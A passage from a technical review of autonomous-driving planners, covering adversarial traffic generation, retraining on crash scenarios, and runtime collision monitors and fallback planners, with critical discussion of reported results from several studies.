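Most of these tests altered a few scenes by hand, and many examined a single plan without carrying it out. They show convincingly that the planner responds to the wrong features, but not how often this leads to a crash. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues, Gerstenecker and colleagues did not retrain the planner on more varied data, so they have yet to confirm that a lack of variety is the cause. The "perfect positions" given to the planner also leave out some objects, such as roadside fences, which PlanT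 2.0 repeatedly hit when oncoming cars crowded its lane.

Gerstenecker and colleagues expect most of their findings to apply to sensor-based planners in CARLA, because the causes they propose lie in the expert and the data. That is plausible for TFv5, which learned from the same expert, but less certain for TFv6, whose expert keeps larger margins.

### Predictions for hostile traffic

None of these experiments used a search to adapt the traffic to the planner, so they don't directly test whether the same causes explain collisions under an attack like KING. That remains an inference, though some of the predictions are quite specific.

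Larger margins should make a planner harder to attack, but not immune. In the left-turn example, the oncoming car would arrive half a second after the turn was complete. It could eliminate that margin by accelerating at about 0.8 m/s². If the planner had learned to wait for a gap of 5 seconds instead of 4, the other car would need about 2.4 m/s², three times as much but still possible for an ordinary car. A planner that reacts during the turn could change both figures.

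The overtaking shortcut looks easier to exploit. An oncoming car could hold back until the ego vehicle has pulled out, then speed up when PlanT 2.0 is least likely to change its plan. A search that changes acceleration step by step, as KING does, might well find this attack without anyone designing it.

TFv6's redesign could create new weaknesses. Its expert ignores road users outside the camera view, so the training data contain few deliberate responses to a car approaching from behind or far to the side. More cautious braking could cause more collisions from behind, which KING counts as successes. If another car forces TFv6 out of its lane, it may have more trouble returning than older models that steered straight at the target point.

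Researchers could test the prediction about margins fairly simply by using the same search method, starting scenes and time limit to attack two copies of TFv5, one trained on PDM-Lite's data and one on the new expert's. Much of the material is available because Nguyen and colleagues have released their data and code. If both copies collided equally often in solvable scenarios, the 11.5 points gained on Longest6 v2 would reflect better handling of CARLA's scripted events and little added protection against hostile drivers.

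## Training on dangerous scenarios

Planners may crash partly because their training data contain too few dangerous encounters, so several groups have tried to make them safer by adding more. The planners tested range from AIM-BEV to camera-based networks trained on real recordings. Collision rates usually fell, but some of the improvement had little to do with the added encounters. Most tests also used adversaries that did not adapt to the retrained planner.

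### From a collision to a training example

An imitation planner can't learn much from a recording of its own crash, which shows what it did wrong but not what it should have done. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore turned KING's collisions into training examples in four steps. They ran KING against AIM-BEV in four CARLA towns, with four adversarial agents per scene. They let the privileged expert drive the scenes that ended in a collision, and kept those it could solve. They recorded the expert's drive through each of these, pairing every bird's-eye-view grid with the waypoints that the expert went on to reach. Then they trained AIM-BEV further on a mixture of the new examples and its original ones:

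$$\omega^* = \underset{\omega}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{o},\, \mathbf{x},\, \mathbf{w}) \,\sim\, \mathcal{D}_{crit} \cup \mathcal{D}_{reg}} \left[ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbf{w},\, \pi_\omega(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{x})\big) \right]$$

Here $\omega$ stands for the weights of the planner $\pi$, $\mathbf{o}$ for the grid, $\mathbf{x}$ for the target point and $\mathbf{w}$ for the expert's waypoints. $\mathcal{D}_{crit}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{reg}$ are the dangerous and ordinary examples. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is still the L1 distance, so only the training data change.

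The ordinary set has 91,000 examples, or 12.6 hours of driving, and the dangerous set has about 8,000. Random draws from the combined data would have made only 8% of the training examples dangerous. Hanselmann and colleagues fixed the share at 40% instead, so they trained the network on each dangerous example about 7.6 times as often as on each ordinary one.

The expert avoids collisions only by braking, so the planner learns from the new data to slow down earlier or wait longer, but not to swerve.

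### What the new data did for AIM-BEV

The search and the filter left around 300 scenarios. Hanselmann and colleagues held out 20% of them for testing, with no starting position of the ego vehicle shared between the training and test sets. They also tested the planner on the 82 scripted intersection routes in Town10, a town absent from both the ordinary and the dangerous training data.

| Further training on | Collision rate, held-out KING scenarios | Collision rate, Town10 | Route completion, Town10 | Driving score, Town10 |
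|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.00% | 17.48% | 93.86 | 86.74 |
| Ordinary traffic only | 57.14% | 19.51% | 95.66 | 86.85 |
| Dangerous scenarios only | 28.57% | 6.10% | 91.92 | 88.37 |
| Both | 28.57% | 8.13% | 94.42 | 90.20 |

Hanselmann and colleagues don't give the exact number of held-out scenarios, but it is almost certainly a multiple of seven, because the collision rates of 57.14% and 28.57% are four-sevenths and two-sevenths and did not vary between three evaluations. Both 56 and 63 would fit. If there were 63 scenarios, the planner trained further on ordinary traffic crashed in 36 and the one trained on both kinds of data crashed in 18.

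The original planner's collision rate is 100% by construction, because a scenario entered the set only if AIM-BEV had crashed in it. Any change to the planner, even a pointless one, could only lower the rate. The run with ordinary traffic is an important control because it included no new dangerous scenarios, yet the rate still fell to 57.14%. That is 60% of the fall from 100% to 28.57% after training on dangerous scenarios. The fairer comparison is between 57.14% and 28.57%, which still means half as many collisions.

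The Town10 result is better evidence, even though the change is smaller, because the routes weren't selected for AIM-BEV's failures and the dangerous cars are controlled by CARLA's scripts rather than by KING. The original planner had 43 collisions in 246 runs. More training on ordinary traffic didn't help, with 48 collisions, but training on both ordinary traffic and dangerous scenarios reduced the number to 20. The expert had 9, so this closed about two-thirds of the gap between the original planner and the expert.

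Repeated drives of the same route add little independent evidence. If we count only the 82 routes and ignore that both planners drove the same ones, the difference between 19.51% and 8.13% is about twice its standard error. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. On the longer routes of the original Longest6 test, Hanselmann and colleagues measured a driving score of 35.38 ± 1.55 before training on both kinds of data and 38.84 ± 2.96 after. That difference is too small relative to the spread to show a clear gain, but it gives no sign of harm.

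### Replayed and re-optimised adversaries

In the held-out scenarios, the adversarial agents repeat the movements that KING had optimised against the original AIM-BEV. They don't respond to the retrained planner, and Hanselmann and colleagues did not run a new search against it.

In the intersection example, the ego vehicle is 16 metres from the crossing point and the other car 20 metres. Both travel at 8 metres per second, and the other car causes a collision by accelerating at 2 m/s². If retraining merely makes the ego vehicle drive at 7 metres per second, it reaches the crossing point after 2.29 seconds, when the other car is already about 3.5 metres past it. The planner then avoids the replayed attack without reacting to the other car. A new search could produce a collision again by reducing the other car's acceleration to about 0.66 m/s².

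The 28.57% can't be compared with KING's success rate of about 80% against the original AIM-BEV. The 80% is the share of scenes in which KING's search found a collision, while the 28.57% is the share of earlier collisions that still happen after retraining. A new search against the retrained planner might find far fewer collisions than the first or nearly as many.

Hanselmann and colleagues attacked TransFuser with KING but retrained only AIM-BEV. TransFuser would have to recognise the same dangers from a camera image and a laser scan, and the expert would sometimes react to cars that TransFuser's sensors can't see. The expert might therefore need the same limits on its knowledge as in *LEAD*, especially since it often brakes for a car that has only just begun to speed up.

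### Camera-based planners and rebuilt scenes

Theocharous and colleagues tried something similar with camera-based planners, using scenes rebuilt from real recordings. Their system, CriticalScenes, picks a point on the ego vehicle's recorded route and plans a path that brings another vehicle there at the same time. It also generates an escape for the planner to copy. The ego vehicle either brakes along its original path or swerves around the other vehicle and returns to the route, following a path found by a search algorithm. Unlike KING, CriticalScenes doesn't use the planner when generating attacks, so they don't target any particular weakness.

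The system made 1,060 attempts from 53 recorded scenes, and 979 gave the threatening vehicle a feasible path. Theocharous and colleagues rendered 259 of these and accepted 188 after checking the geometry and images. They trained the planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 of them together with 100 ordinary scenes, and held out 20 from other recordings. They kept the image-processing parts of both planners fixed, so training could change only motion prediction and planning.

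In open-loop tests on the 20 held-out scenarios, the error in UniAD's planned position after 3 seconds fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres, and its collision rate at that point fell from 9.64% to 3.63%. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 10.82% to 7.69%, although its position error rose from 1.97 to 2.39 metres.

UniAD's starting error looks suspicious because it was already 7.18 metres after one second. A planner that stood still while the reference car drove at 26 km/h would have about the same error. SparseDrive's error on the same scenes was 0.63 metres. Much of UniAD's gain may therefore come from adapting to the generated scenes in general, and much less from learning to avoid collisions.

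UniAD's closed-loop results on NeuroNCAP are much less impressive. Each row in the table covers 2,000 runs, and the score is out of 5.

| Planner | Frontal | Stationary | Side | Overall collision rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 1.82 |
| UniAD, retrained | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% | 1.94 |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% | 3.00 |
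| SparseDrive, expanded | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% | 2.85 |
| SparseDrive, expanded and retrained | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% | 3.96 |

UniAD's overall rate fell by 1.5 percentage points, about one standard error even if all 2,000 runs were independent. The planner hit fewer stationary vehicles but slightly more oncoming and crossing ones. The open-loop results alone had suggested a much larger safety improvement.

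SparseDrive plans by choosing from a fixed set of candidate paths and adjusting them. The original set has 18 paths, six each for turning left, going straight and turning right. Theocharous and colleagues added nine based on the generated escapes. Adding these paths without retraining made the planner worse, since it had not learned when to use them. After retraining, the collision rate fell to 28.2%, a relative reduction of 46.5% from the original.

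Theocharous and colleagues hypothesize that SparseDrive benefited more because its menu contained ready-made evasive paths. Testing this would require retraining SparseDrive with the original 18 paths. Their comparison also lacks a planner trained further on ordinary scenes only, the control that was so informative for AIM-BEV. SparseDrive's closed-loop performance peaked after two of five rounds of training, so they reported the version from that point. If they judged the peak on NeuroNCAP, the study's only closed-loop test, the 28.2% is somewhat inflated.

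### Attacks made for one planner

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, combined rendered camera images with attacks optimised against a specific planner. Computing time had been the obstacle, because a search needs dozens of attempts per scene and rendering one 5.4-second clip for six cameras takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor. They estimate that a search that rendered every attempt would need roughly 4,300 processor-hours to produce 50 scenes.

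They got around this by building a stand-in for the planner. It keeps an exact copy of the planner's last stage, the planning head, which turns internal features into a driving path. A small network replaces the earlier stages and produces similar features directly from the true positions of the road users. The search can then adjust another car's steering and acceleration using gradients that pass through the planning head, including the indirect gradient path that KING leaves out. To avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, the search groups its attacks by angle of approach and timing, keeps the closest encounter of each type, and then chooses one per scene.

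A separate solver searches for the escape path that stays farthest from the attacker, after allowing one second of reaction time. If even that path comes closer than 4 metres to the attacker, the solver rejects the scene. This removed 15% of the attacks. Only the 50 final scenes needed rendering, so search and rendering together took about 100 processor-hours per planner.

SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 28.0% to 12.2% after training on these scenes mixed with ordinary recordings. The rate for DiffusionDrive, another camera-based planner, fell from 37.5% to 19.2% after the same training. Seyam and colleagues retrained only the planning heads. They had found that DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, which suggests that perception was rarely the problem.

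SparseDrive's starting rate in this study was 28.0%, whereas Theocharous and colleagues measured 52.7% for the same planner on the same test, and 28.2% after retraining. The change within each study is informative, but because the starting rates differ so much, the final rates of 12.2% and 28.2% don't show which method is better.

Seyam and colleagues also trained DiffusionDrive on the scenes made for SparseDrive. This lowered its collision rate by only 6.7 points, compared with 18.3 points when it trained on its own scenes. Both sets contained 50 scenes from the same renderer, so the difference is good evidence that targeting a planner's own weaknesses helps.

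It is also a reason to repeat the attack after retraining. If the most useful scenes depend so strongly on the planner, a retrained planner may have different weaknesses from those the old scenes exposed. Neither NeuroNCAP nor Challenger, the study's two dangerous-traffic tests, searches for new weaknesses. But retraining doesn't change the perception network, so Seyam and colleagues could probably put the new planning head into the same stand-in and search again, using about 30 processor-hours.

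### Learning without an escape to copy

All of these methods need an example of a successful escape. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025, a different team from AdvSim's) avoids this requirement. Its planner, SafeFusion, also chooses from a set of paths. For each training scene, a simulator tries every path and scores it for collisions, progress, comfort and other qualities. The network learns to predict these scores, so it can learn from crashes as well as escapes.

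A language model turned written descriptions of crashes into rough scene layouts, and a traffic model turned these into movements. Filters kept scenes in which the cars followed their lanes, a collision occurred and at least one candidate path avoided it. This left 1,902 of the 53,510 generated scenes, 1,702 for training and 200 for testing. At every stage, SafeFusion received a map and the true outlines of other road users instead of sensor data.

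On the 200 test scenes, the combined score rose from 0.266 for the original planner to 0.415, the paper's headline gain of 56%. But the original planner had also learned to imitate human driving, and dropping the imitation part without adding any collision scenes raised the score to 0.336. As with AIM-BEV, this control accounts for a large part of the apparent effect, in this case nearly half. Adding the collision scenes raised the score of the better baseline by 23%.

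Wang and colleagues call their test of SafeFusion non-reactive closed-loop, but it scores single 4-second plans, as NAVSIM does, and is open-loop in the same sense. Given UniAD's results, a planner that has to keep replanning may not show the same gain.

### Adversaries that change during training

Reinforcement learning also works without recorded escapes, and makes it easier to update the attacks as the planner improves. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes the aim as a contest between the driving policy $\pi$ and the behaviour $f$ of the surrounding traffic:

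$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; J(\pi, f)$$

$J$ is the policy's expected reward and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of feasible traffic behaviours. The inner step searches for traffic that makes the current policy do badly, and the outer step trains the policy to do better in that traffic. Repeating both steps means the policy always trains against attacks on its latest version.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared fixed and adaptive attacks in *Adv-BMT*. Their generator places a new vehicle in contact with the ego vehicle at the moment of impact, and a traffic model predicts backwards how that vehicle could have got there. It outputs vehicle paths but no camera images. They used it to train a reinforcement-learning agent in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on 500 recorded Waymo scenes and an equal number of dangerous versions. They repeated the training with eight random seeds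 and compared their generator with others, including CAT, an earlier method for adversarial training. The table gives average collision rates on 100 unmodified scenes and on 100 with an added attacker.

| Training scenes | Unmodified scenes | Scenes with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo recordings only | 14% | 30% |
| With fixed attacks from CAT | 14% | 29% |
| With fixed attacks from Adv-BMT | 11% | 25% |
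| With adaptive attacks from CAT | 10% | 22% |
| With adaptive attacks from Adv-BMT | 9% | 22% |

Training on fixed attacks from CAT barely helped, but training on adaptive ones reduced collisions by about a quarter in the scenes with an attacker. With adaptive attacks, the choice of generator had almost no effect on the collision rate. This suggests that keeping the attacks up to date can matter more than how they are generated. For Adv-BMT, switching from fixed to adaptive attacks changed the collision rate in these scenes by only 3 points, which could be chance given the spread between seeds.

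The adversary adapted during training, but in the test it did not adapt to the final agent, because the attacker in each scene follows a path designed around the recorded human drive. Liu and colleagues also note that they tested only reinforcement-learning policies, so the results don't show that an imitation planner such as TransFuser would benefit equally.

Two studies develop this approach further. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) updates the adversary and the driving policy in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) uses only solvable attacks and selects those the policy can learn most from. It reports a crash rate 26% lower, in relative terms, than ordinary adversarial training, using 59% as many training steps. In its experiments, solvable attacks also led to better final performance than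 unrestricted ones, which supports the filtering that Hanselmann and colleagues used for AIM-BEV.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation for planners that use cameras, because each round needs new images. Theocharous and colleagues describe World Engine, which rebuilds risky events from real driving logs as realistic interactive scenes. It varies how the other road users behave and trains planners in these scenes by reinforcement learning. Unlike CriticalScenes, it relies on events that the logs already contain.

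### How far the gains carry over

The studies differ in how hard their tests are and in what they show about ordinary driving. The last column compares each planner before and after dangerous scenes were added to its training.

| Study | Planner and input | Adversaries in the test | Closed loop? | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanselmann and colleagues | AIM-BEV; true grid | Replayed KING attacks; CARLA scripts | Yes | Longest6 score 35.4 to 38.8 |
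| Theocharous and colleagues | UniAD, SparseDrive; cameras | NeuroNCAP | Yes | 3-second path error: UniAD 1.77 to 1.73 m, SparseDrive 0.95 to 1.62 m |
| Seyam and colleagues | SparseDrive, DiffusionDrive; cameras | NeuroNCAP | Yes | Largely preserved |
| Wang and colleagues (SafeFusion) | Menu-based planner; true outlines and map | Scenes from the training generator | No | Score 0.831 to 0.832 |
| Liu and colleagues | Reinforcement-learning agent in MetaDrive | Scenes from the training generator | Yes | Route completion 72% to 74% (adaptive attacks) |

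AIM-BEV's improvement in Town10 is the clearest evidence that gains can carry over to a new kind of adversary, because it was trained on optimised attacks and tested on scripted ones. Seyam and colleagues' planners were also tested on scenarios from a different source and renderer than those used in training. CriticalScenes provides weaker evidence because, although its scenes come from a different renderer than NeuroNCAP's, its crossing, oncoming and stationary vehicles closely match NeuroNCAP's three categories. The added adversaries in all five studies are vehicles, so these studies provide no evidence that the training would help with a pig, a group of pedestrians in the lane or a wall.

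Training on dangerous scenarios did little harm to ordinary driving when the training mixture included enough ordinary data. When AIM-BEV trained on dangerous scenarios alone, it had the fewest collisions in Town10 but completed less of its routes. SafeFusion showed the same trade-off. Its score in ordinary traffic was unchanged when it trained on ten batches of ordinary data for each batch of collision scenes. With five, it avoided more collisions in the dangerous scenes, but its score in ordinary traffic fell from 0.831 to 0.802. It also made less progress in ordinary traffic, and its collision-avoidance score there fell from 0.981 to 0.967.

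SparseDrive's larger path error after training on CriticalScenes is harder to interpret. On ordinary nuScenes recordings, its planned position after 3 seconds was 1.62 metres from the human driver's, up from 0.95, and its collision rate rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. A planner can differ from a human driver by that much and still drive safely, for example by keeping a larger distance from other road users. These results are not enough to tell whether SparseDrive became more careful or less accurate, because the collision rates are too low and the test depends too much on recorded traffic. That would require a closed-loop test in ordinary traffic.

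## Safety checks that run while the car drives

Unlike extra training, a runtime check leaves the planner's network unchanged and examines its output during the drive. A monitor estimates whether the planned path is dangerous. If the monitor raises an alarm, the system either brakes or hands control to a fallback planner that works out a different path. The monitor may miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and even after a correct alarm the fallback planner may fail to find a safe path.

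### A fallback planner for TransFuser++

In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) added both parts to TransFuser++. They call the design "dual-process", after a psychological theory that separates quick intuition from slower reasoning. TransFuser++ drives in routine traffic, and a planner with explicit rules takes over when the path looks too risky. The team used publicly released weights without naming the version, so the network could be version 4 or 5.

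The monitor works with risk fields, which assign a number to every point on a map of 64 by 64 metres around the ego vehicle. Each road user adds a bell-shaped hill:

$$U(x, y) = \sum_n A_n \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{u_n^2}{\sigma_{x,n}^2} + \frac{v_n^2}{\sigma_{y,n}^2}\right)\right)$$

Here $u_n$ and $v_n$ are the distances of the point from the centre of object $n$, measured along and across the object's heading. The height $A_n$ is 2, 3 or 4 for a car of low, medium or high risk and up to 7 for a pedestrian. The widths $\sigma$ grow with the object's size. A medium-risk car has a risk of 3 at its centre, 1.82 one standard deviation away and 0.41 two standard deviations away. The road layout adds further risk, such as 4 off the road and 3 in an oncoming lane.

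Written rules with priorities set these values. By default, the ego vehicle has right of way at an intersection. It loses right of way if the light is red, or if an emergency vehicle is expected to enter within 10 seconds or is less than 20 metres away. The intersection itself then receives a risk of 4.

To check a path, the monitor estimates the ego vehicle's position at intervals of 0.15 seconds, up to 20 steps ahead. It assumes that every other vehicle keeps its speed and steering angle. It then adds up all the risk at each future position and takes the highest value:

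$$R_{max} = \max_k \, \mathrm{risk}_k(x_k, y_k)$$

If this maximum exceeds 0.7, model predictive control takes over. It uses a model of the car's motion and the monitor's risk fields to search for the steering and acceleration that lead towards the goal with the least risk, and repeats the search as the scene changes.

The monitor checks only a short distance ahead, because TransFuser++'s path covers only about 12.5 metres, or 1.25 seconds of driving at 10 metres per second. At 15 metres per second, the fallback's top speed, the car needs about 14 metres to stop even under the fallback's hardest braking. A hazard at the end of the path may therefore trigger the switch too late. Like the experts that trained TransFuser, the monitor also can't predict a last-moment swerve.

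### Red-light runners at four intersections

Janssen and colleagues tested one type of scenario in CARLA, in which another vehicle runs a red light as the ego vehicle approaches. They started the event when the ego vehicle was 20, 23, 27 or 30 metres from the middle of the intersection. The other vehicle was an ambulance or an ordinary car, travelling at one of five speeds from 35 to 55 km/h. Across four intersections, this makes 160 combinations. For comparison, they also ran TFv6 with a ResNet-34 image network and no fallback.

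| Driver | Hit the other vehicle | Hit a roadside object | Total | Share of 160 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 48 | 0 | 48 | 30.0% |
| TransFuser++ with fallback | 5 | 7 | 12 | 7.5% |
| TFv6 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 5.0% |

The paper's headline figure, an 89% reduction in collisions, counts only collisions with the other vehicle. The fallback also caused seven crashes in which it steered away from the other vehicle along a path that turned too sharply for the car to follow, and the car hit a tree or fence. TransFuser++ had no crashes of this kind on its own. With these crashes included, the total falls from 48 to 12, a 75% reduction. The counts ignore impact speed, so it's unclear whether hitting a tree or fence was less severe than hitting the other vehicle would have been.

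All seven crashes seem to have happened in the 40 runs at intersection D, where the other vehicle comes from the front instead of the side. Janssen and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between the steering the fallback requested and the steering the controller carried out, which better tuning might fix.

A larger problem is that the monitor had information TransFuser++ lacks. The outlines of other vehicles came from TransFuser++'s own detections, but the simulator supplied their exact speeds and lanes, the map, and labels identifying the ambulances, which a real car would have to recognise for itself. In the 80 ambulance runs, the label alone can make the intersection count as too risky to enter, whatever path the ambulance takes.

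The system also ran slower than real time. The CARLA simulator can pause until each calculation finishes, but a real car keeps moving, and at 50 km/h it covers almost 7 metres in half a second.

Janssen and colleagues set the threshold of 0.7 empirically and don't report testing it on a separate set of scenarios. They also report no results from ordinary drives, so we don't know how often the fallback would take over needlessly. *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises hand-written risk fields for depending on chosen coefficients and thresholds. Its planner learns which of two situations is riskier instead of copying absolute risk scores.

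### Better training or an added check?

TFv6 had eight collisions using only its own sensors. That is four fewer than TransFuser++ had with the fallback, but a difference that small in 160 runs could easily be chance. The result still shows that a better planner can avoid most of these collisions without rules or privileged information. It can't be attributed to training alone, because TFv6 also has a different design and more sensors. Red-light runners are also a standard CARLA event, so TFv6's training should have prepared it well for them.

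Janssen and colleagues didn't try their fallback with TFv6, but *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a simpler check to it. The guard calculates limits for TFv6's commands from five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, speed, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering. If a command exceeds a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest permitted one rather than planning a new path.

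On Fail2Drive's changed routes, the guard raised TFv6's success rate from 70.7% to 81.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and those with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. On the familiar routes, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. The size of the gain on the changed routes is uncertain, because its standard error is up to 6 percentage points if we ignore that both versions drove the same 100 routes. Even so, the results suggest that better training and added checks prevent partly different failures, since TFv6's training helps with CARLA's standard events and the guard helps when an unfamiliar object blocks the path.

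### Predicting a planner's own collisions

A monitor can also learn to recognise danger instead of following written rules. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one called RiskMonitor. Many planners are trained with a collision loss, a penalty that is above zero when the planned path comes too close to another road user. Calculating this loss requires everyone's true future positions, which aren't known during a drive, so RiskMonitor uses a small network to predict whether the loss will be above zero.

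Xiong and colleagues count a plan as a collision if another road user comes within 1 metre of the ego vehicle in the next 3 seconds. This definition includes near misses and covers about 8% of the planners' paths on ordinary nuScenes recordings. They keep the planner frozen while training the monitor. RiskMonitor-T takes as input the internal features the planner uses to plan its own path and predict those of other road users. RiskMonitor-G also receives the distances between the planned path and each road user's predicted path.

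RiskMonitor-G was tested on four camera-based planners, UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive, but not on any TransFuser model. TransFuser++ detects other vehicles but doesn't forecast their paths, so RiskMonitor-G would need those forecasts from another source.

The table reports AUROC and average precision. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous plan gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50%. Average precision summarises the share of alarms that are correct across alarm thresholds, and guessing gives about 8%.

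| Method | UniAD, AUROC | UniAD, average precision | VAD, AUROC | VAD, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.0% | 11.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Deep ensemble | 81.5% | 42.7% | 70.0% | 30.4% |
| Overlap rule | 78.6% | 36.6% | 71.6% | 37.9% |
| RiskMonitor-T | 82.4% | 36.0% | 85.1% | 40.2% |
| RiskMonitor-G | 90.3% | 61.8% | 90.7% | 51.0% |

Monte Carlo dropout, a common way to estimate uncertainty, randomly switches off parts of the network several times and measures how much the plan changes. The deep ensemble retrains parts of the planner five times and counts how many of the copies predict a collision. The overlap rule checks whether the planned path crosses the planner's own forecasts for other road users.

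Dropout did worst, and on NeuroNCAP's dangerous scenes it did no better than guessing. A planner can have low uncertainty about its path even when that path leads to a crash. RiskMonitor-G had a significantly higher AUROC than every alternative on all four planners. RiskMonitor-T did not clearly improve on the overlap rule in average precision, so most of the gain came from adding the explicit distances.

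Xiong and colleagues then let the monitors stop the car in NeuroNCAP's closed-loop test. As soon as the risk reached a threshold, UniAD's car braked to a stop and stayed there. The table shows each version's collision rate over 1,000 runs.

| Scenario | UniAD with correction | With overlap rule | With RiskMonitor-T | With RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
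| Frontal | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Overall | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The simple rule achieved about three-quarters of RiskMonitor-G's overall reduction. UniAD's own forecasts therefore contained enough information to avoid many of these crashes if the car had braked in response. The learned monitors helped most with oncoming vehicles, possibly because an early stop keeps the ego vehicle away from the point where the other car's fixed path crosses its lane.

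### Missed dangers and needless braking

Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also stops the car more often for no reason. Suppose a car has $D$ dangerous and $S$ safe encounters with other road users. The monitor catches a share $r$ of the dangers and flags a share $f$ of the safe encounters. If every missed danger ends in a crash, every caught one is avoided, and a needless stop has a probability $q$ of causing a crash from behind, the expected number of crashes is

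$$D(1 - r) + S f q$$

Suppose a car has 10,000 encounters and the share that are dangerous, $q$, is 1 in 200. A sensitive setting catches 90% of the dangerous encounters and flags 5% of the safe ones, while a strict setting catches 60% and flags 0.5%.

| Setting | Expected crashes with 10 dangerous encounters | Expected crashes with 1 dangerous encounter |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 | 1 |
| Sensitive | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 0.1 + 2.5 = 2.6 |
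| Strict | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 | 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 |

The monitor's sensitive setting is best when there are ten dangerous encounters, but when there is only one, it causes more crashes than having no monitor. The right threshold therefore depends on how rare real dangers are, so it can't be chosen using a test that contains only dangerous scenes. In NeuroNCAP or the red-light runs, for example, a car that always stopped early could score very well.

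Xiong and colleagues measured both missed collisions and false alarms on 50 minutes of ordinary nuScenes driving. When they allowed one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G detected between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. When they allowed one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. Either false-alarm rate would be intolerable if each alarm stopped the car. Measuring a more acceptable rate, such as one false alarm an hour, would require far more driving data, and Xiong and colleagues don't claim that the system is ready for real roads.

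Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard delayed the car in closed-loop driving by making it more cautious. On Fail2Drive, the share of routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score on the changed routes rose only from 79.5 to 80.0, because it penalises delays as well as collisions. *Beyond Infraction Scores* similarly criticises measures that depend on reaching the goal, because they treat a correct stop in front of a gap too narrow to pass the same as a failure.

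A check could also become more cautious only when the planner's input looks unfamiliar. Borquez and Fisac (2026) tested this on simulated small racing cars in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*. On a track with less grip than the safety filter assumed, a permissive filter crashed in 10 of 60 laps, while a cautious one completed all 60. A filter that became more cautious when the laser scan looked unfamiliar also completed all 60, and was half a second faster per lap than the cautious one. There were no other cars on the track, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform in traffic. The method also works only when danger coincides with unfamiliar input, so it would not become more cautious if a familiar-looking car were on a collision course.

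### Agents the planner doesn't see

In Janssen and colleagues' system, a road user that TransFuser++ fails to detect adds nothing to the risk field. The simulator provides exact speeds only for detected objects, so those speeds don't help with undetected ones. The monitor would probably have missed the obstacle that TransFuser++ ignored in its LiDAR data. The fallback uses the same risk field, so it could have planned a path straight through that obstacle.

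Sharing the planner's perception may not limit a monitor much when the other road user is an ordinary vehicle. Seyam and colleagues found that SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive had each detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their NeuroNCAP collisions, so a monitor using the same perception could in principle warn of nearly all of them. The share could be much lower for collisions with a pig or a pile of hay bales.

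Xiong and colleagues separated collisions with objects the planner had detected from collisions with objects it had missed. Missed objects accounted for 11% to 21% of collisions. The table shows how many collisions of each kind RiskMonitor-G caught at a threshold that flagged 10% of safe plans.

| Planner | Detected objects | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 78.8% | 17.5% |
| VAD | 69.8% | 75.0% |
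| GenAD | 77.0% | 63.8% |
| SparseDrive | 72.9% | 77.6% |

The monitor caught only about 7 of 40 objects that UniAD had missed, and random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 4. UniAD passes only the road users it is tracking to its later stages, and the monitor receives nothing else. With VAD, the monitor reads the 100 most likely candidates, including some too weak to count as detections, which may be why it did much better. A shared perception network can thus contain information about an object that the planner has missed, but the monitor can use that information only if the planner hasn't already discarded it.

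A separate detector avoids some of this dependence. *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks planned paths against its own detections and searches for another manoeuvre if none of the paths is safe. On Fail2Drive, it nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, though in some runs the car stopped permanently instead. It uses extra detectors trained on pedestrians and static obstacles, so the improvement may not extend to objects that those detectors also fail to recognise.

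Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard also uses radar to detect solid objects without having to identify them. This let it brake for an unfamiliar object and for a painted wall that TFv6 was accelerating towards. The guard responds only to objects close to TFv6's planned path, so that it doesn't stop for every parked car or signpost. It can't produce a new path, so when TFv6 planned to drive in the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car, which stayed there until the run timed out.
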